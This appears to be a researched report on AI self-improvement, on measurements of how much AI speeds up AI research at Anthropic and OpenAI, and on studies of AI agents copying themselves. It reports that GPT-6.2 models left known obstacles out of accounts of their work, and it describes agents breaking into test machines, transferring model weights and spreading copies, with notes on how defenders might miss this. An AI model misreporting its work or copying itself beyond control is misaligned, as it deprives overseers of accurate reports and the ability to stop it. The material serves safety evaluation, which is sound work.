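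However, when the starting instructions contained planted mistakes, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, rewriting raised the score by 5.4 points. A follow-up study prevented the model from changing the answer format and tested the instructions on questions not used in the editing. After eight rounds, scores had risen by 13 to 15 points for instructions with a planted mistake and by almost nothing for those without one. The models were small and the mistakes artificial, but the pattern fits the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose designers deliberately started with a very basic agent. Such an agent has many flaws that each affect many tasks, and the gains may shrink once it has fixed them.

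### Rewriting the part that proposes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed change to the agent's code, and no agent could alter that procedure. The method also relies on the agent's task using the same skill as editing its own code. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at rewriting itself, but this may not be true of an agent that gets better at judging research papers.

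In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure that proposes changes editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The system still uses the archive and the tests. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents.

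On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the hyperagents' score rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewing program designed by people. The starting score is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in a format that the test could not read, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Another task was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. There the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. Versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand reached 59% and 0.35, and the differences were not statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore removed the need for manual adaptation but did not clearly outperform the hand-adapted versions. On Polyglot, they improved about as much as the original system.

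A further experiment separated skill at a task from skill at improving. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and allowed it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. In the median run, the original meta agent made no progress, while the evolved ones raised the score from 0% to 63%. An evolved meta agent did almost as well when it started from the original task agent, but an evolved task agent with the original meta agent gained only 10 points. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machines had evolved on the same earlier tasks, but nothing useful carried over to the new one.

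The evolved meta agents had added a record of each version's score and a memory of what had worked. The memory included a note that an earlier correction had gone too far, so that the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers. Both additions are general aids to research, which is probably why they helped with a new task.

So a system can learn something about how to improve itself and use it elsewhere, although in this case the benefit was mainly a head start. When the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 64% and runs that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues state that their hyperagent results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

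### Retraining the weights

A new scaffold can make better use of a model, but to change what the model has learned, a system has to retrain the model's weights. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning for many questions, keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, trains the model on them, and repeats. People supply the questions and answers, and the training procedure stays fixed. Chen and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer lets through faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck, so the model trains on that reasoning too.

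SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model to write its own training data. Given a new text, the model produces notes or examples based on it, and a program trains the model's weights on these. The retrained model then answers questions about the text without seeing it. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones. The model changes its own weights this way, but people still choose the texts, the questions and the training algorithm.

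Other methods train a model without an outside judge or without outside questions. In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own answers. It tends to give high scores to mistakes it is confident about, and training on those scores reinforces the mistakes. In self-play methods such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model invents problems and solves them. According to Chen and colleagues, this works remarkably well where a program can check the answers. But the part that invents problems can settle on a narrow range that earns rewards, which leaves the part that solves them little new to learn from. Training can be unstable even when the reward comes from a genuine check of whether the answers are correct. In one series of coding experiments with such a check, the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

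Repeatedly training models on their predecessors' unfiltered output leads to model collapse, in which rare outputs disappear first. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024. Suppose one answer in a thousand has some unusual feature, and a model generates 1,000 answers to train its successor. The chance that none of them has the feature is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor has no example of the feature to learn from, and later generations are unlikely to recover it. Other rare features disappear in the same way, so the outputs become more and more alike.

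Fresh data from people or the world counters this loss. A filter such as STaR's list of correct answers also brings in outside information, but it cannot restore kinds of answers that the model no longer produces. Chen and colleagues conclude that no practical system has to train only on its own output, but that nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough.

The most complete retraining loop in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, which ran a model with 30 billion weights through four rounds of the later stages of training over several weeks. People set the goal and the range of changes it could try. Without further human involvement, the system proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of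 about 4,000. Partway through the process, the system's internal test scores kept reaching new highs while the external score stayed flat. The system noticed this and began to count a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. An automatic loop can therefore sometimes detect that its own measure has become unreliable, at least when it has an external score for comparison.

### Improving the machinery that trains models

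AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs that people give it. Some of those programs help to train Google's models, but AlphaEvolve does not change its own scaffold or weights. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to software for computing on encrypted data, adds that only correct, high-ranking programs return to the population. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve can divide the population into groups that evolve separately, or keep the best program of each of several kinds.

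According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made an important routine for multiplying matrices 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Large gains in one part of a complex process often produce only small gains overall. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses of AlphaEvolve, including designing circuits and improving compiler-generated code.

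Gemini models also generate the proposals inside AlphaEvolve, so cheaper training can indirectly improve AlphaEvolve. People connect the steps of this loop by choosing which programs to improve and putting the results into use. They also need to specify exactly what they want, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring so that the system would produce valid solutions.

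Speed and many mathematical results are unusually easy to check. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable judges, followed by tests that run a program, models trained or instructed to judge, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. They find that systems with more reliable judges have shown stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

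### The parts of the loop that remain human

In most of the work that Chen and colleagues survey, an automatic test evaluates each change and people audit the results. People also write the tests, though some researchers have begun to automate that. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, lets agents and their evaluators evolve together, because a fixed test stops being useful once the agents have mastered it. It is unclear whether this improves the evaluations. An evaluator that changes along with the agents could become stricter as they improve, or it could learn to share their mistakes.

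Models are also still poor at recording what they have learned in a form that other agents can use. The SkillsBench benchmark tests "skills", which are written procedures, often with code, that an agent loads when needed. Skills written by people raised agents' task completion rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference. Later methods improve such skills by testing and revising them, which again requires a reliable test.

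Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part to automate. Chen and colleagues distinguish between judging a proposed research direction and coming up with one. The ability to judge proposals can be measured to some extent. In SoundnessBench, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated, and the models were consistently too optimistic. Coming up with a direction also involves noticing when a question is no longer worth pursuing, even though the scores are still going up. Chen and colleagues think a benchmark for that ability could be built, but say none exists.

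## How much does AI now speed up AI research?

AI companies publish figures on how much their models help to build the next ones. The figures range from less than two to twelve times, partly because they measure different things: the share of a company's code that AI writes, researcher output (how much more a person gets done with AI than without it), the rate of capability gain (how quickly new models improve on tests), and the amount of work AI does with little or no human help. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without making the company's models improve any faster, if writing code had never been what slowed progress.

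### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, according to *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic essay that also gave the figure of 80% of merged code. The essay says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the comparison measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

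Suppose a research project takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours instead of 40, so a researcher can finish about 1.8 times as many projects. Even instant coding would only double the number. In general, if coding takes up a share p of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

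1 / (1 − p + p/k)

times faster.

The researcher in this example also merges only 1.8 times as much code, because each project needs the same amount as before. To merge eight times as much, they would need about 4.5 times as much code per project. Some of the extra code might be valuable, such as experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to write, but some might just be a wordier version of the same program.

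Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. On that assumption, the standard economic models he considers all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researcher output at Anthropic. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The speedup also depends on how much of the job is coding. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times the code then gives 2.8 times the research if coding is half the work, but 1.7 times if it is a quarter.

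Researchers give much higher numbers when asked directly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found the company's staff survey to be weak evidence. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people answer such questions. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools are far better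 now, but people may still be poor judges of how much time they save.

It is also unclear what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain literally. On that reading, Anthropic should be as happy with its AI as it would be with no AI and employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, considered it very unlikely that the company's AI was worth that much. People who report large gains may be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI, or counting work they would never have bothered to do by hand.

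Tests on specific tasks don't rely on self-report, but they cover only a small part of the job. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and notes that nobody has audited the company's figures. A large speed-up in one program doesn't necessarily make training much faster overall, as AlphaEvolve's small effect on Gemini's training time showed.

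### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the rate of capability gain comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team examined the company for 11 weeks between August and October. According to Zvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length, the team had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staff numbers. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

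The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch's index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, using

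expected score = σ(a(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models and tests link them.

An analyst can measure acceleration by fitting one line to the index scores of models from before October 2025 and another to those since, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic's progress became nearly twice as fast. This assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points are easier to gain near the top, part of the measured acceleration comes from the scale.

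The result also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The lower figure may reflect Anthropic partly catching up with its rivals, which would speed up its own progress without advancing the industry's frontier as much. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks with clear answers.

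Other things can look like faster research, most obviously a one-off increase in training compute. When Mythos Preview scored unusually well earlier in 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered this one of the two most plausible explanations. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested it was about five times as large. Forecasting AI Futures likewise warned, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that the jump might be temporary and that Anthropic might be tuning its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. METR saw the compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is probably the most valuable result of its access, because outsiders could only guess at compute from prices.

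Epoch AI points out that more frequent releases can also make progress look faster. It tests for this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models instead of assuming that progress stands still until the next release. Unreleased models raise a similar problem. According to Zvi, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included Anthropic's latest internal models, which had finished training between July and October. If an analysis dated the newest models from the end of their training but older ones from their later public release, the recent line would be too steep.

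METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. This does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the additional AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without it, progress would be about 1.18 times as fast, so the assistance makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI was already helping before October 2025, so its full contribution is somewhat larger.

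### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's figures were lower than METR's, partly because they measured something different. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 Risk Report described its research as significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the current rate of progress with an earlier one, so both could be true. Anthropic also said it had become less confident in its assessment because models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to register further improvement.

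The private version of the August report put the speed-up closer to a doubling, with a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results and risks, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Zvi.

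The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because companies tie their safety commitments to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to determine in which month a company passes a factor of two.

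METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, data, and the compute available for training and experiments, and found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this result because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more information. Even without a bottleneck, the speed-up may not be self-reinforcing, because that also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

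Readers cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which of them relied on redacted material. It said that the public "has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal". METR also relied on Anthropic, which chose what to show it and refused a small number of its requests for data.

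Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The company had an incentive to overstate its progress, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors like fast progress. It also had an incentive to understate it, because admitting that it had crossed a safety threshold would be inconvenient.

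### Choosing experiments

If AI sped up only coding, researchers' judgement would soon limit the overall speed-up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can supply some of that judgement. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark sets the problem in advance and measures the other two skills.

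TasteVal separates judgement from coding by splitting the work between two roles. A Researcher, either a model or a human expert, describes each experiment in words. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results, without being told whether the Researcher is human. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours in total. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resistant to adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details of the tasks secret so that models cannot be trained on them.

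Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford attempted the tasks. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparing models. A model's compute multiplier is the number of chip hours the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the number the model needed. If the expert used 40 chip hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2.

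The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 1.68, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be worse than the experts. Both models refused one of the tasks, so their figures come from the other seven. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that.

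However, the models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled at a steady rate of about every 14.6 months throughout the period. The two trends are compatible if progress on a task slows down towards the end. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 to gain the last 5%. A model that does only slightly better than the expert at the 20-hour mark matches the expert's final result in half the time, which gives it a multiplier of 2. So a small improvement in results can appear as a large saving in time. That saving is real for a company short of chips, but it doesn't mean that models are reaching much better solutions than people.

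Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which may overstate how useful the models are in ordinary research. But running a model costs so much less than employing an expert that spending the same amount on the model might improve its results considerably. Because people chose the problems, TasteVal does not show whether models can recognise which questions are worth asking, the gap that Chen and colleagues identified.

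### Research with little human help

According to McCandlish's statement, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

Anthropic tracks this shift with an automation index. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's claim that its models lead about a quarter of its AI research and development. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development gives the share as 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that a model "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation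 is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. That is a long way to extend a few months of data, especially if the last tasks to automate are also the hardest.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, in September 2026, that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. Such a system can save a researcher a lot of time even if it can't work alone.

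On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses both for AI self-improvement. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the first externally released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold, and Sol does not meet it. An unreleased model may have met the threshold earlier.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, defined its High level as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model could meet this definition by increasing researchers' output, without doing any research alone. The next level, Critical, required full automation of AI research. One sign would be that OpenAI could, for several months, keep producing new generations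 of models in a fifth of the time each took in 2024.

The system card also reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A supervisor who relies on an AI research assistant's reports may therefore not realise that an experiment went wrong. Such omissions can do more harm when a model does more work between human checks.

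### Training a model from start to finish

Huang and colleagues tested how well agents can carry out a large part of model development without people. In RSI Arena, ten models from different companies each trained a copy of the same Nvidia base model, which has about 30 billion weights. The base model could continue a text but had not learned when to end an answer. Each agent had six days, up to 1,000 hours of chip time and $300 for its own running costs to turn the base model into a useful assistant. The agents chose the training data, wrote the code and decided which version to submit.

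All ten produced working assistants. To rate them, Huang and colleagues compared each one with the assistant that Nvidia had made from the same base model:

progress = 100 × (agent's score − base score) / (Nvidia's score − base score).

A model no better than the base scores 0, and one equal to Nvidia's scores 100. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, achieved a median score of 76 across 12 benchmarks. In blind comparisons of answers, people rated its assistant at 1,161 points and Nvidia's at 1,182, which means Nvidia's would win about 53% of the time. After a statistical adjustment for answer length and formatting, the two were level.

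Using more compute did not reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and used only 19 hours of chip time, but people preferred its assistant to two others whose agents had used about 1,000 hours each. The agents also reproduced a known method rather than inventing one. They followed similar recipes, mostly training on publicly available examples of good answers.

In a second stage, each agent received people's votes on its assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to Nvidia's in the adjusted ratings, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most. It had been giving very short answers, and their typical length rose from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words). People tend to prefer longer answers, so votes can reward length as well as quality. The instructions did not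 include safety, and the assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score on a test of this willingness rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

RSI Arena shows that agents can run a complete development cycle at small scale when the goal is clear and the methods are public. But the agents were training a fairly small model, not their own successors. They started from a base model that Nvidia had built and trained it to approach a standard that Nvidia's engineers had already reached.

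Agents did less well at more open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects, so the agents could not find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers who had done the original projects rejected both pieces of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results on one of the questions, so the problem was probably not specific to one model. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the agents failed even though humans had already chosen the research question, which is the most important choice.

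## Can today's AI systems copy themselves?

Copying itself is easier for an AI agent than doing AI research, because it doesn't have to discover anything. It has to move some large files and get ordinary software running on another machine. Some open models could do this by late 2024 if researchers provided the machine. By 2026 some could also break into a poorly protected test machine and install themselves there. But no published test covers the whole process in realistic conditions, from getting the weights to keeping the copies running while people try to remove them.

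### What a copy needs

To copy itself, an AI agent needs access to its own weights, a machine with enough memory to run them, and a working installation on that machine. It also needs money or credit to rent the machine, unless it takes over somebody else's. The copy lasts only as long as somebody pays for the machine or the machine's owner leaves it running.

To run a copy of a model, the chips need enough memory to hold its weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 GB. Many high-end AI chips have 80 GB of memory, so the model needs two of them, which leaves 20 GB for its working data. A model with a trillion weights fills about 1 TB even at one byte each, so it would need at least 13 of these chips. A typical AI server has eight, with 640 GB in total. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would reduce the model to about 500 GB, which would fit on one such server.

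Sending 140 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, and sending 1 TB takes more than two hours.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour. That comes to between $44,000 and $70,000 a year for one copy of a mid-sized model. At the same rates, two eight-chip servers for a trillion-weight model would cost $350,000 to $560,000 a year. A copy that rents its hardware legitimately has to earn that much or find someone to pay.

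### Open and closed models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Such a model doesn't need to send its weights to another machine to copy itself there, because the new machine can download them from a public website. The weights of closed models, such as Claude and GPT, stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send text to those servers and get text back. Even when an agent's scaffold runs on a user's laptop, the model's weights stay on the servers.

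A closed model would therefore have to get its weights out of a protected system before it could copy itself. The company's chips use the weights to calculate each word, but running on those chips doesn't give the model a file that it can open and send.

An agent built on a closed model can still copy its scaffold and connect the copy to the same company's service. This partial copy works only while the company accepts its requests and someone pays for the account. The company can therefore disable all such copies at once, whereas nobody can recall open weights after their release.

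*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) explains that a "copy" of an agent based on OpenAI's o1 would stop working as soon as OpenAI turned off its server. Most replication experiments use open models for this reason.

### The Fudan experiments

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They gave each model a scaffold that let it run commands, and told it to create a running copy of itself on the same device. The device already held the weights and the scaffold's code, and had enough chips for two copies. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy.

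Llama succeeded in five of ten trials (95% confidence interval about 19% to 81%) and Qwen in nine of ten (56% to nearly 100%). Both models could do the task, but ten trials each are too few to establish that Qwen was better at it.

The failures were often basic. In three trials Llama never found a way to replicate. In some cases it left out the running model that a working copy needs, or started a dummy program in its place. In another failed trial, the agent identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the one running its own model, which ended the trial.

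The "red line" in the title refers to statements by researchers and companies that AI should not be able to replicate itself. OpenAI's safety rules at the time classed self-replication as a critical risk. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI has since moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases, and Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards.

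A second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models, with between about 1.7 billion and 123 billion weights, on a harder task. Each agent had to copy itself to a separate machine, which meant logging in, moving its files, finding and installing missing software, and starting both the model and the scaffold. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. One of the successful models had only about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a good personal computer. Models with higher general ability tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69.

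The agents in the second study still had a lot of help. The researchers gave them login details for a service that immediately provided a machine with a suitable chip. The agents' files included scripts for starting the model, although the agents had to find them and work out how to use them. Nobody charged for the machine or tried to remove the copy. Air and colleagues object that such experiments give the agent access to its target from the start. The Fudan studies are good evidence that fairly small models can handle the installation, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could obtain a machine or keep it.

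### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the steps of replication separately. Its benchmark RepliBench, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 20 task families in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, replicating onto that compute, and persisting there. The tasks are simplified versions of real situations. For example, agents have to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy compute from a cloud provider.

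Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. But an agent gets ten attempts at each task, and the task counts as solved if any attempt works, so a score above 50% shows only that the agent can sometimes do a task. An agent that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

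The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worst at copying themselves onto that compute and keeping access to it.

AISI considered these models unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of five steps, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all five only 8% of the time. In practice an agent can often retry a step, which raises the odds, but some mistakes alert a bank or a cloud provider and can't be undone.

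The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, similarly concluded that current systems could not reliably combine the abilities needed to escape human control over long periods in real environments. It noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on RepliBench's tasks for obtaining compute but were less consistent on the others.

### Do the two lines of evidence conflict?

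*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, rates studies on whether they measure what they claim to measure, whether they cover the whole ability, and whether their results carry over to real conditions. The second Fudan study and RepliBench both do well on the first question and get a caution on the other two. The review counts the Fudan study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Under its rules, such a tie makes the overall verdict "speculative", which describes the state of the evidence rather than the probability that a system can replicate.

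The two results conflict less than the verdict suggests. The Fudan agents completed a short version of the process on a machine they were given, while RepliBench also tests whether agents can get machines and keep them. A model could therefore pass the Fudan test and fail much of RepliBench. Uuk and colleagues point out that neither study shows sustained replication past realistic obstacles. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so their verdict covers systems from before the recent gains.

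### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave agents the address of a test machine but no login, which removed one of the main kinds of help in the Fudan experiments. The agent had to find a weakness, take control of the machine, copy a model and scaffold onto it, and get the copy to answer requests.

The open models copied their own weights. The closed models couldn't, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model whose files take up about 119 GB. The table shows how far several models got, excluding attempts they refused.

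| Model doing the copying | Took control of the machine | Transferred the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The Claude models almost always got into the machine, so their improvement came from the later steps. Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights but rarely got the copy to work, while Opus 4.6 usually did both. Installation had been among the weakest stages in AISI's 2025 results, so models seem to have improved quickly at a step that had held them back. OpenAI's models also improved, from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Many of the remaining failures had ordinary causes, such as transfers that took too long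 or agents that reached the model's limit on input text.

Refusals strongly affect some of these figures. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all attempts.

Claude's 81% doesn't count as self-replication by the definition used here, because the resulting copy runs on Qwen. Any further copying would depend on Qwen's abilities, so the 81% applies only to the first generation, and later ones would do much worse.

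Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of the attempts they did not refuse. In the next generation, that rate was 6%, and only six of 421 attempts succeeded when refusals were included. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. This one successful run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work.

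A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy has to make more than 1/p attempts. At a 9% success rate, that means at least 12 attempts. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy might need most of a day even if new targets were always available and as easy as those in the test.

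Real targets would usually be harder than the test machines, which each had a deliberate weakness, had none of the usual defences and already contained suitable chips. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also argued that a company with even moderate monitoring would notice transfers of 100 GB.

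Air and colleagues accept most of these limits. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines with the right chips that an agent can reach and break into. But they think defenders might not notice the copying, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models. They also note that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That figure dates from 2024 and mostly reflects human intruders, who seldom need to move 100 GB or occupy expensive chips, so companies may detect an AI intruder sooner.

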